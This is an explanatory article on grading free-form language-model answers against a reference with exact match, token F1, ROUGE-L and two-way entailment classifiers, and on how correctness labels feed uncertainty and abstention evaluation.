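# Bi-entailment as a test of whether a free-form answer is correct

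## How free-form answers are graded against a reference

Bi-entailment tests whether a free-form answer to a question is correct. It counts the answer as correct if the answer and a reference answer from a dataset each imply the other. Researchers use it to score language models' answers and to study methods that let a model decline a question when it is unsure. Older tests compare the two texts word by word.

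A program can grade a multiple-choice exam by checking letters, but a model that writes its own answer can be right in many different wordings. The evaluator therefore needs a grading rule, a procedure that takes the model's answer and a stored reference answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, call the model's answer the candidate. Some datasets hold several references for a question, and the grader then keeps the best match.

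If the question is "When did the Titanic sink?" and the reference answer is "15 April 1912", a model might return the same date ("15 april 1912."), reword it ("April 15, 1912"), add a true detail ("15 April 1912, after striking an iceberg"), stay vague ("In 1912"), or get it wrong ("14 April 1912", the night of the collision). Most people would accept the first three and reject the last. Whether the vague answer is acceptable depends on how much precision the question calls for. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) divides answers more finely, into eight classes, and separates a right answer with true additions from a right answer with a false claim mixed in.

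### Exact match

Exact match accepts an answer only if its text, after light cleaning, equals the text of a reference. The cleaning usually follows *SQuAD* (2016), a large dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its official scoring script, in the copy that Hugging Face hosts, lowercases the text, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. Of the five Titanic answers, only the first passes. The reworded date and the date with the iceberg fail along with the wrong one.

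The cleaning script deletes punctuation without putting a space in its place, so "Napoleon's" becomes "napoleons" and no longer matches "Napoleon", although Bulian and colleagues give the two as equivalent answers to a question about whose army liberated Warsaw. The same step turns "3.5" into "35", so exact match can also accept a wrong number.

Exact match also rejects some human answers. When *SQuAD* graded one person's answers against other people's, exact match accepted 77.0% of them, and most mismatches came from inessential words ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"). The rule is still used because it takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) examined fourteen papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models, and twelve of them graded with exact match or with token F1, a more lenient measure. *BOS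 Summary* (2026) still reports both, with the same cleaning.

### Token F1 and ROUGE-L

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The script splits the two cleaned texts into words (tokens) and counts how many they share. Precision P is that count divided by the length of the model's answer, recall R is the count divided by the length of the reference, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The answer "15 April 1912, after striking an iceberg" has six words after cleaning, which removes "an". The reference has three words, and all three appear in the answer. So precision is P = 3/6, recall is R = 3/3, and F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

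ROUGE-L also accounts for word order. Lin designed it in *ROUGE* to grade summaries. It replaces the count of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision and recall are then calculated as before, and so is the final score if the two are weighted equally. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" keeps three of the four words in order and scores 0.75. The candidate "the gunman kill police", which reverses who killed whom, keeps only two and scores 0.5.

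On the Titanic answers, with the same cleaning throughout, the three measures come out as follows.

| Model's answer | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 april 1912. | accept | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| April 15, 1912 | reject | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 15 April 1912, after striking an iceberg | reject | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| In 1912 | reject | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 14 April 1912 | reject | 0.67 | 0.67 |

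These measures give a number between 0 and 1, so labelling an answer "correct" or "incorrect" requires a cutoff. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, counted an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L against the reference was above 0.3. All five Titanic answers score above 0.3, including the wrong one. A cutoff of 0.7 would reject the answer with the wrong date, but it would also reject the correct answer that mentions the iceberg. No cutoff can separate those two answers, because they have the same score.

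Li and colleagues give a similar pair of examples. "Joseph Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5 against the reference "Joe Biden", and so does "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021", but under their rules, which come from trivia competitions, only the first is correct. Bulian and colleagues compared token F1 with over 23,000 human ratings of answers to SQuAD questions. Among answers that shared at least one word with the reference, the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable answers was similar at low and high scores, so an answer that scores 0.6 is not twice as correct as one that scores 0.3. In their examples, "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim, and "0.5–1.4 m" scores zero against the equivalent "50–140 cm".

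### Entailment and its three labels

Entailment is a relation between the meanings of two texts. In logic, one statement entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. Language processing uses a looser definition. Under the competition guidelines in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a text entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the text would typically conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may draw on background knowledge, but the hypothesis must not follow from that knowledge alone. For example, a reader who already knows when the Titanic sank cannot accept a hypothesis based only on that knowledge.

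Under the definition, the hypothesis only has to be "most likely" true. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, who organised the first of these competitions, discuss a borderline case in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A news sentence reports a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. He could in theory have been wounded that May and died the next year, but the annotators still marked the pair as entailment.

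Entailment can hold in one direction but not the other. "The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912" entails "The Titanic sank in 1912", but the second sentence does not entail the first because it does not give the day. Entailment also holds between statements, so it does not apply to a bare date. The annotators of 2005 dealt with this by combining the question and answer into one sentence. For example, they turned "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and an answer taken from a news text into "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister".

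That competition had only two verdicts, true and false. The usual scheme today has three labels, and Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained them to paid annotators through photo captions. Given the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", a second caption could be

- definitely true ("There are animals outdoors"), which is *entailment*;
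- possibly true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick"), which is *neutral*;
- definitely false ("The pets are sitting on a couch"), which is *contradiction*.

Two texts contradict each other only if they describe the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" can both be true if they refer to different boats. Answers to the same question normally share a subject, so "14 April 1912" and "15 April 1912" contradict each other. Still, people sometimes disagree about the labels. When Bowman and colleagues had about a tenth of their pairs labelled five times, at least three labels agreed for 98% of those pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%.

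An entailment model is a classifier trained on pairs of this kind, and its task is called natural language inference (NLI). The model takes a premise and a hypothesis, in that order. Yotkova and colleagues describe its output as a probability for each of the three labels. Swapping the two texts can change the result, as it should with the Titanic sentences.

### What the correctness label is for

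Any grading rule gives each answer a correctness label. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the rule a "correctness function" and list human annotators, ROUGE and language models prompted to judge answers among the common choices. The simplest use of the labels is to compute accuracy, the share of answers that the rule marks correct.

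Researchers also use correctness labels to test uncertainty scores, which are meant to be higher when a model's answer is more likely to be wrong. Many papers instead use confidence scores, which are meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. One crude uncertainty score is the number of different meanings a model gives when asked the same question ten times. Kuhn and colleagues tried this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was correct and 3.89 when it was incorrect. To make this comparison, they first had to label each answer as correct or incorrect, which they did with their ROUGE-L cutoff.

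The standard measure of how well an uncertainty score separates incorrect answers from correct ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as one half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has an AUROC of 0.5.

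| Answer | Distinct meanings in ten samples | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | correct |
| B | 2 | correct |
| C | 3 | incorrect |
| D | 5 | correct |
| E | 6 | incorrect |
| F | 8 | incorrect |

Pairing each of the three incorrect answers with each of the three correct ones gives nine pairs. The incorrect answer has the higher count in eight of them, all except C against D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

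A third use of the labels is to decide when a model should abstain, or decline to answer. The designer sets a threshold, and the model answers only when its uncertainty is at or below it. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. With a threshold of 2, the model gives answers A and B, for a coverage of 33% and no errors. With a threshold of 3, it also gives C, which is wrong, so one answer in three is wrong. With a threshold of 5, it also gives D, which is correct, so coverage reaches 67% and the error rate falls to 25%. If the model never abstains, half its answers are wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) varies the threshold across its whole range and plots the error rate against coverage.

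Where to stop on that curve depends on how bad a mistake is. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) set the penalty with a number τ between 0 and 1: a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability p of being correct scores p − τ on average, so the model should answer when p is above τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. Their system learned to estimate p from exact-match labels. When they later reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 that exact match had marked wrong but that they judged correct. They did not draw the sample at random, so this is not an estimate of the overall error rate. *COIN* (2025), another method for selective answering, can take its labels from an entailment model applied in both directions.

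A single wrong label can change all of these numbers. Suppose answer A in the table is correct but oddly worded, and the grading rule marks it incorrect. Accuracy drops from three in six to two in six. The uncertainty score now puts five of the eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in the right order, so the AUROC falls from 0.89 to 0.63. A designer who tolerates one error in four could previously let the model answer four of the six questions. Now no threshold brings the measured error rate below one half, so the model would have to abstain on all six, even though its answers and uncertainty scores are the same as before.

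## Why entailment in both directions can replace exact match

Unlike exact match, which compares wording, bi-entailment compares the claims in two answers, so it can accept a correct answer that the dataset's writers didn't think to list.

The definition starts by combining each answer with its question to make a full statement. Let s(a) be the statement for the model's answer and s(r) the statement for the reference. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, define paraphrase for any two sentences, and their definition carries over to answers. The two answers bi-entail each other when

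- s(r), together with background knowledge B, entails s(a), and
- s(a), together with B, entails s(r).

B stands for the knowledge that all users of the language share, and entailment has its strict logical sense. The argument that such an answer is correct is as follows.

1. The reference is true.
2. The reference entails the model's answer.
3. Therefore the model's answer is true.
4. The reference contains everything that the question asks for.
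5. The model's answer entails the reference.
6. Therefore the model's answer contains everything that the question asks for.

If the reference is true and entails the answer, then the answer is true by the definition of entailment, provided that the background knowledge is true as well. If the reference is complete and the answer entails it, then the answer is complete too, because entailments chain together: a reader can work out from the answer whatever they could work out from the reference. An answer that is both true and complete is correct. Both directions need checking, since an answer can be true but incomplete, or cover everything the question asks for and still contain a falsehood.

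### What each direction blocks

Suppose the question is "When did people first land on the Moon?" and the reference is "1969".

| Model's answer | Reference entails answer | Answer entails reference |
|---|---|---|
| It was in 1969 | yes | yes |
| in the 1960s | yes | no |
| 1968 or 1969 | yes | no |
| 1969, on Apollo 12 | no | yes |
| 1968 | no | no |

If the landing took place in 1969, it took place in the 1960s, so the answer "in the 1960s" is true. But it is also compatible with nine other years, so a reader could not recover the reference from it. The same is true of "1968 or 1969", which leaves two possible years even though it contains the reference word for word. A grader that checked only whether the reference entails the answer would accept both answers. It would also accept "at some point in history", so a model could get full marks on every date question by repeating that phrase.

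"1969, on Apollo 12" has the opposite fault. It entails the reference because it includes the right year, but it adds a false claim, since the first landing was on Apollo 11. A grader that checked only whether the answer entails the reference would accept it. A grader that also requires the reference to entail the answer would reject it, because the reference does not mention a mission. For the same reason, the stricter grader would also reject "1969, on Apollo 11", even though it is true.

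A model cannot pass by listing every year from 1961 to 1970. If the list means "one of these years", it does not entail the reference, "1969". If it means that the first landing happened in all of them, it is a contradiction, which in logic entails every statement, including the reference. But the reference does not entail the contradiction.

Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, call an answer "superior" if it entails the reference and "inferior" if the reference entails it. An answer that is both is equivalent to the reference. In their example, the question is where the television series *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed, and the reference is "Oak Island". The answer "On Oak Island, a small island off the coast of Nova Scotia, Canada" is superior, and "Nova Scotia, Canada" is inferior.

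### Why the relation depends on the question

As Kuhn and colleagues point out, "Paris" on its own is not a claim. But as an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

Whether two answers match can also depend on the question. "Paris" and "the French capital" are interchangeable as answers to "Where did the 2024 Summer Olympics take place?", at least for readers who know the capital of France. They are not interchangeable as answers to "What is the capital of France?", because "The capital of France is the French capital" would be true whatever the city was. Vu and Moschitti (2021) point out in *AVA* that the same answer and reference can match under one question but not another. They therefore built a grading model that takes the question as an input along with the two answers.

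A question often supplies details that an answer can leave out. "4 July" and "4 July 1776" are equivalent answers to "On what day in 1776 did Congress adopt the Declaration of Independence?", but if the question is only "When did Congress adopt the Declaration of Independence?", the shorter answer lacks the year. Students rely on this when they write exam answers. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which a girl has found a brown mineral and a black one, and the question is how she will know which is harder. One student wrote, "The harder will leave a scratch on the other." Without the question, a reader cannot tell what "the other" is. Dzikovska and colleagues therefore treated the question and the student's answer together as the text that should entail the reference answer.

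In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) define two answers as equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, in every possible situation compatible with the question. The Moon question presupposes exactly one first landing, so "1968" and "1969" cannot both be true. The definition gives an odd result when no situation is compatible with the question. There is no largest prime number, so any two answers to "What is the largest prime number?" count as equivalent, because there is no compatible situation in which one is true and the other false.

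### A wider equivalence relation than exact match

For a fixed question and fixed background knowledge, logical bi-entailment is an equivalence relation. It has three properties:

- It is *reflexive*: every answer bi-entails itself, because a statement is true whenever it is true.
- It is *symmetric*: if answer a bi-entails answer b, then b bi-entails a, because the definition requires the same two entailments in either case.
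- It is *transitive*: if a bi-entails b and b bi-entails c, then a bi-entails c. Wherever a is true, b is true, and wherever b is true, c is true, so a entails c. The same reasoning in reverse shows that c entails a.

One-way entailment lacks the second property, as "1969" and "in the 1960s" show.

These properties make an answer's label independent of how the dataset's writers phrased the reference. If they had written "in 1969" or "nineteen sixty-nine" instead of "1969", every answer would keep its label. Under exact match, each of these three references would accept a different set of answers.

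Exact match is an equivalence relation too, since "has the same cleaned text as" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Two answers to the same question with the same text make the same claim, so bi-entailment accepts every pair that exact match accepts, as well as rewordings. The exceptions are pairs where cleaning the text erases a difference in meaning, as when it turns "3.5" into "35". Apart from those cases, an answer that exactly matches a true and complete reference is itself true and complete. With bi-entailment, the same holds for answers that make the reference's claim in different words.

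A cutoff on word overlap does not give an equivalence relation, because the matches it produces need not be transitive. If a grader counts two dates as matching when their token F1 is at least 0.5, "15 April 1912" matches "14 April 1912", and "14 April 1912" matches "14 May 1912", with a score of 0.67 each time. But "15 April 1912" and "14 May 1912" score only 0.33 and do not match.

Transitivity can fail under the everyday sense of entailment, which only requires the second statement to be most likely true given the first. "Tweety is a penguin" entails "Tweety is a bird", and most people who know only that Tweety is a bird would conclude that Tweety can fly, but "Tweety is a penguin" does not entail "Tweety can fly". Dong and colleagues tested how often such failures occur in practice by running an entailment model on sets of three sampled answers. The model's judgments of one-way entailment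 were transitive in 97.0% of cases.

### What the argument assumes

The six-step argument shows that an answer that passes the test is correct. A grading rule should also ensure that an answer that fails is wrong. Marking a wrong answer correct is a *false acceptance*, and marking a correct answer wrong is a *false rejection*. A true and complete reference is enough to prevent false acceptances, as long as the judgments of entailment are accurate. To prevent false rejections, the question must also have a single right answer, and people must agree on how detailed that answer should be and share the relevant background knowledge.

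**The reference must be true.** If it is false, any answer that bi-entails it is also false, so the grader accepts only wrong answers and rejects correct ones. This would now happen with a 2015 dataset that gives "Barack Obama" as the current president of the United States. For this reason, the test set that Yao and Barbosa used leaves out questions with outdated references.

Bi-entailment suits questions with a single right answer. Yotkova and colleagues point out that completely different lists can all be correct answers to a question such as "Name three cities in Europe". Neither "Paris, Rome and Vienna" nor "Oslo, Madrid and Prague" entails the other. Adding references helps only when there are few right answers, and fifty cities already give 19,600 possible sets of three. Dzikovska and colleagues removed questions with several correct answers from their data because such questions did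 not fit the entailment approach.

The argument treats the reference as the standard for how much detail an answer should contain. Yao and Barbosa object that a valid answer need not be equivalent to the reference, since it may be vaguer or more specific. Teachers' marks offer some evidence on this. In *Annotating Entailment Relations for Shortanswer Questions*, Ostermann, Horbach and Pinkal studied 1,032 answers by learners of German to reading-comprehension questions. Annotators with a background in linguistics compared each answer with a teacher's target answer, without knowing its mark. The marks distinguished simply correct answers from those with something missing, something extra, or both.

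| Relation between the two answers | Answers | Marked simply correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 206 | 194 (94%) |
| Only the learner's answer entails the target | 98 | 73 (74%) |
| Only the target entails the learner's answer | 148 | 74 (50%) |

The first row supports the argument that bi-entailment is enough for correctness. The other rows show how much the judgment of an answer depends on its level of detail. Under a simpler correct/incorrect mark, teachers accepted nearly all the more specific answers in the second row and many of the vaguer ones. Ostermann and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted vaguer answers because target answers are often more exhaustive than a teacher expects a learner to be. In one case, the question was what paper production needs and the target was wood, water and energy, but the teacher accepted an answer that mentioned only wood.

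Only about half of the answers that teachers marked correct were equivalent to the reference answer. A grader that required entailment in both directions would have rejected the rest, even if it judged entailment perfectly. It would probably reject a smaller share of correct answers to trivia questions, where the reference is usually a single name or date and leaves less room for variation.

Whether two answers entail each other can depend on background knowledge. If the reference for "Who wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*?" is "Mark Twain", then "Samuel Clemens" is also correct, because Mark Twain was his pen name. A reader who does not know this cannot infer either answer from the other. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis give another example. If we assume only that whatever a person painted is that person's work, then "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the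 work of Leonardo da Vinci". The reverse fails, because a work could also be a sculpture or a symphony. If we also assume that the Mona Lisa is a painting, the reverse holds too, so the sentences are equivalent.

Someone therefore has to decide what counts as background knowledge, and Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis acknowledge that this can be unclear. The Oak Island example has the same difficulty, because "Oak Island" entails "Nova Scotia, Canada" only for a reader who knows where the island is. For that reader, the longer answer that Yao and Barbosa call superior adds very little to the reference and is nearly equivalent to it.

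Adding knowledge to B does not always improve the test. If B contained every true fact, it would include the year of the Moon landing, so "in the 1960s" together with B would entail "1969", and every true answer would pass, however vague. The competition rule that a hypothesis must not follow from background knowledge alone prevents this. Arithmetic causes a similar problem for the strict definition, even without background knowledge. The statements "7 × 8 is 56" and "7 × 8 is an even number" are both true in every possible situation, so each strictly entails the other. A human judge would still reject "an even number" as an answer to "What is 7 × 8?", because nobody could get from it to 56 without doing the multiplication again. For questions like this, the everyday sense of entailment works better than the logical one.

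### From paraphrase to grading

The idea is older than language models. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis wrote in their survey that "paraphrasing can be seen as bidirectional textual entailment", and they traced the first computational work on both subjects to a 1968 paper by Culicover, who wanted to find passages that answered people's questions. In practice, researchers applied the idea loosely. Most people would treat "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" and "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" as paraphrases, although the second leaves open whether the bridge is finished. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis therefore describe paraphrases as conveying the same, or almost the same, information. They also list scoring student answers against reference answers as a possible use.

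Dzikovska and colleagues ran a competition in 2013 on grading student answers, with about 3,000 answers on basic electricity and electronics and about 10,000 on other science topics. They labelled an answer "correct" if it was a complete and correct paraphrase of the reference, which suggests entailment in both directions. But when they restated the task in terms of entailment, they required only that the student's answer entail the reference. In a sample they checked, this one-way test produced no false acceptances, since no answer with another label entailed the reference. It did falsely reject some correct answers that did not fully entail the reference, because teachers had given credit for points the students left unstated.

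Kuhn and colleagues brought the two-way test to language models in 2023, to calculate an uncertainty score rather than to check correctness. They sampled several answers to the same question from one model and grouped those that entailed each other. Because entailment is transitive, each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group. Sorting ten answers into two groups takes at most 17 comparisons, instead of the 45 needed to check every pair. To test the method, they labelled 300 generated answers by hand for sameness of meaning, and found the automatic judgments 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages.

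Grouping answers requires less than grading them, because two false answers can belong in the same group. Grading uses the same relation but treats one of the two answers as the truth, so it also depends on the assumptions about the reference. The accuracy figures from Kuhn and colleagues measure how well an entailment model recognises answers with the same meaning, not how often the resulting grades would agree with a human's. For their own grading, Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L, not bi-entailment.

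Later work used entailment to grade answers, though not always in both directions. In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied models that can abstain. To stop exact match from making these models abstain too often, they accepted any answer that entails the reference, so "1969, on Apollo 12" would pass. Yao and Barbosa accept entailment in either direction, so "in the 1960s" would pass too. *COIN* cites Kuhn and colleagues as a precedent for its two-way option. Yotkova and colleagues also check both directions, but they combine the results into a score between 0 and 1 and give 85% of the weight to whether the reference entails the answer.

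## How an entailment model produces the label

An entailment model compares one ordered pair of texts at a time, so a grader has to run it twice and then turn two verdicts into one label. The usual choice is DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model that classifies text instead of writing it, with training on MNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs. The grader works through five steps:

1. Prepare the model's answer and the reference as two texts.
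2. Run the classifier with the answer first, to test whether the answer entails the reference.
3. Run it with the reference first, to test whether the reference entails the answer.
4. Read each output as entailment, neutral or contradiction.
5. Combine the two verdicts into "correct" or "incorrect".

*COIN* applies the strict rule at the last step, counting the answer as correct only if both verdicts are entailment. Other papers differ in how they prepare the texts, read the outputs or combine the verdicts, and any of these choices can change the label.

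Most of the steps below use an example adapted from *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026). The question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the reference is "Charles Darwin", and the model's answer is "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859". Both the answer and the added date are correct.

### Preparing the two texts

| Preparation | Reference | Model's answer |
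|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | Charles Darwin | Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859 |
| Question prefixed | Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? Charles Darwin | Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859 |
| Rewritten as statements | Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*. | Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. |

Bare answers can be given to the classifier without any preparation. *COIN* describes the classifier's input as the answer and the reference, and does not mention the question. But a name on its own is not a statement, and the classifier has no label for that case, so it returns one of its three labels anyway. Without the question, it also cannot tell when "Paris" and "the French capital" are interchangeable.

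The common compromise is to put the question before each answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, then check whether one joined text entails the other. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) does the same. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) also labels the parts, and gives the classifier "question: … answer: …" as one text and "question: … ground truth: …" as the other.

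This only requires joining strings, but a question followed by a fragment is unlike most of the classifier's training data. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, point out that entailment models are trained on complete sentences. They still used DeBERTa-large with the prompt attached for question answering, but switched to a general-purpose language model for a task built on unfinished passages. Attaching a ten-word question to two one-word answers also produces texts that differ in only one word, so a classifier that relies on shared words could label different answers as equivalent.

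Rewriting each answer as a statement best matches the definition of bi-entailment and the classifier's training data. The annotators of the 2005 entailment competition did this by hand. Ilia and Aziz turned questions and responses into affirmative sentences for a related purpose, to check whether a passage supports a response. At scale, a program or a language model has to do the rewriting, and it must not correct the answer's errors. If it turned "1969, on Apollo 12" into "People first landed on the Moon in 1969", the false detail about Apollo 12 would be lost before the classifier ran.

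Another option is to prompt the model to answer in full sentences from the start. One of the prompts in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* requires a subject, a verb and an object. The reference answers still need rewriting, but only once per dataset.

### Two runs and six probabilities

In each run, the classifier reads both texts together, with a marker between them, and produces three numbers called logits, one per label. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

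p(label) = exp(logit of that label) / (sum of exp(logit) over the three labels).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, for example. For the Darwin pair, suppose that the two runs give these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Run | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | entailment |
| Reference first | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.03 | neutral |

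The longer answer implies that Darwin wrote the book, so the answer-first run returns entailment. The reference does not give a year, so the reference-first run returns neutral by a small margin.

"Neutral" is the hardest of the three labels to interpret. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) notes that it covers both unrelated texts and cases where the second text is more specific than the first, and that annotators agree on it less than on the other two labels. Running the model again with the texts swapped helps tell these cases apart. If one run returns neutral and the other returns entailment, one text is a more detailed version of the other. If both return neutral, the texts may be unrelated, or each may contain something the other lacks. For example, "July 1969" and "1969, on Apollo 11" are both true of the first Moon landing, but neither entails the other.

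### Strict and relaxed rules

Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, use a looser rule than *COIN*. Their system asks a user clarifying questions before it answers, and one of their tests consists of 100 puzzles in which it must work out the hidden explanation of a strange situation. The benchmark's original measure compared characters, so a random reshuffling of the reference's letters could get a perfect score. They replaced it with two entailment runs, and they accept an answer if

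- neither run returns contradiction, and
- the runs do not both return neutral.

An answer passes if there is entailment in both directions, or entailment in one direction and neutral in the other. Echarghaoui and colleagues argue that one-way entailment often comes from a correct answer that leaves out minor details.

Farquhar and colleagues, who released code for semantic entropy (the uncertainty score that Kuhn and colleagues calculate from grouped answers), describe the same non-strict rule as requiring that at least one text entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They used this rule to group short answers about people's biographies. DeBERTa missed slightly more genuine entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, so requiring it to find entailment in both directions would have split up answers that belonged together. Two answers can therefore pass the non-strict rule either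 because one leaves out details or because the classifier missed an entailment, and the label does not show which.

The grid shows all nine pairs of verdicts. BALAR's rule and the non-strict rule for semantic entropy accept the same three cells, so "relaxed" refers to both.

| | Reference first: entailment | Reference first: neutral | Reference first: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer first: entailment** | strict and relaxed accept | only relaxed accepts | both reject |
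| **Answer first: neutral** | only relaxed accepts | both reject | both reject |
| **Answer first: contradiction** | both reject | both reject | both reject |

*RAmBLA* (2024), a framework for testing language models as biomedical assistants, lists "entailment and entailment" and "one entailment, one neutral" as separate options for combining the runs. The relaxed rule accepts either result.

Four of the nine cells contain exactly one contradiction, and a perfect classifier should almost never produce them. Under the definition in *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), contradiction is symmetric, meaning that if A rules out B, then B rules out A. So when only one run returns contradiction, either the classifier has made a mistake or one of the texts contradicts itself.

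*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* includes an example of a self-contradictory answer. The question is which state contains the most northerly part of mainland Australia, and the answer is "It is in Queensland, in Western Australia". The example labels this as entailing "Queensland", which is reasonable. But "Queensland" contradicts the longer answer, because Queensland and Western Australia are different states. A rule that accepted any one-way entailment would accept this answer, while the relaxed rule's no-contradiction condition rejects it if the classifier detects the contradiction. With a perfect classifier, this condition makes no difference when neither statement contradicts itself, because one statement cannot then entail the other and also be contradicted by it.

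The relaxed rule suits references that are more or less detailed than they need to be. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question is when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answers "1 October 1998", and the reference gives only the year. The answer fails the strict rule but passes the relaxed one. Farquhar and colleagues comment that the difference between the day and the year is probably irrelevant in this context.

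But the relaxed rule accepts answers that the second direction is meant to reject, such as "at some point in history" and "1969, on Apollo 12" for the Moon question.

The relaxed rule also makes the label depend on how the reference is phrased. "1968" matches "in the 1960s", and "in the 1960s" matches "1969", but "1968" and "1969" contradict each other, so the rule is not an equivalence relation. When the correct answer is 1969, the wrong answer "1968" would pass if the dataset's writers had used "in the 1960s" as the reference.

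### Top labels and thresholds

Taking the top label discards its probability. With three labels, entailment can be the top label with a probability just above one third, and the verdict is the same as at 0.99. A grader can instead set a threshold on the entailment probability in each run. A threshold of 0.5 or more is at least as strict as taking the top label, apart from exact ties, because no other label can then have a higher probability. A lower threshold can accept a pair whose top label is neutral.

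Some methods combine the two entailment probabilities before applying any threshold. Averaging them is another option in *RAmBLA*. *Entailment Probability*, a documentation page for a CVS Health software library, describes the same average, which the library uses to score how much a model's sampled answers agree.

Averaging the two entailment probabilities tests both directions only if the threshold is high. If the average must reach t, each probability must be at least 2t − 1. At t = 0.5, an answer can pass with a probability of 0 in one direction if the other is 1. At t = 0.9, both probabilities must be at least 0.8.

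*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) adds a check for contradiction. It compares pairs of sampled answers, but the formula would work for an answer and a reference too. Let p and q be the entailment probabilities in the two directions, and let B be 1 if both contradiction probabilities are below a set limit and 0 otherwise. The score is

s = λ × B × (p + q)/2 + (1 − λ) × max(p, q),

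and the two texts match if s reaches a threshold. With λ = 1, which the paper calls strict mode, the score is the average of p and q, and it drops to zero if either run shows too much contradiction. With λ = 0, the loose mode, only the larger probability counts. Even the strict mode is weaker than the strict rule, since a high value of p can make up for a low value of q.

*Revisiting NLI* runs the entailment model once, with the answer first, and keeps the entailment probability as a score. This tests whether the answer contains the reference and deliberately allows the extra context that chatbots tend to add, but it does not test whether that context is true.

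These rules give different labels to the Darwin answer, even though the classifier's output is the same each time:

| Rule | Values compared | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, top labels | entailment, neutral | incorrect |
| Relaxed, top labels | entailment, neutral | correct |
| Each direction at least 0.5 | 0.96 and 0.42 | incorrect |
| Each direction at least 0.4 | 0.96 and 0.42 | correct |
| Average at least 0.5 | 0.69 | correct |
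| Average at least 0.7 | 0.69 | incorrect |
| Answer first only, at least 0.5 | 0.96 | correct |

The rules that accept this answer would probably also accept "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1895", which has the wrong year. The reference does not mention a year, so the classifier cannot check the date against it, and the probabilities could be similar.

Real classifiers can be less sure than in this example. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions and found an average entailment probability of 0.291 over the two directions. The average would have been about 0.5 or higher if the classifier had been nearly certain every time that the long answer entailed the short one, so the long answers' added detail cannot fully explain the low average.

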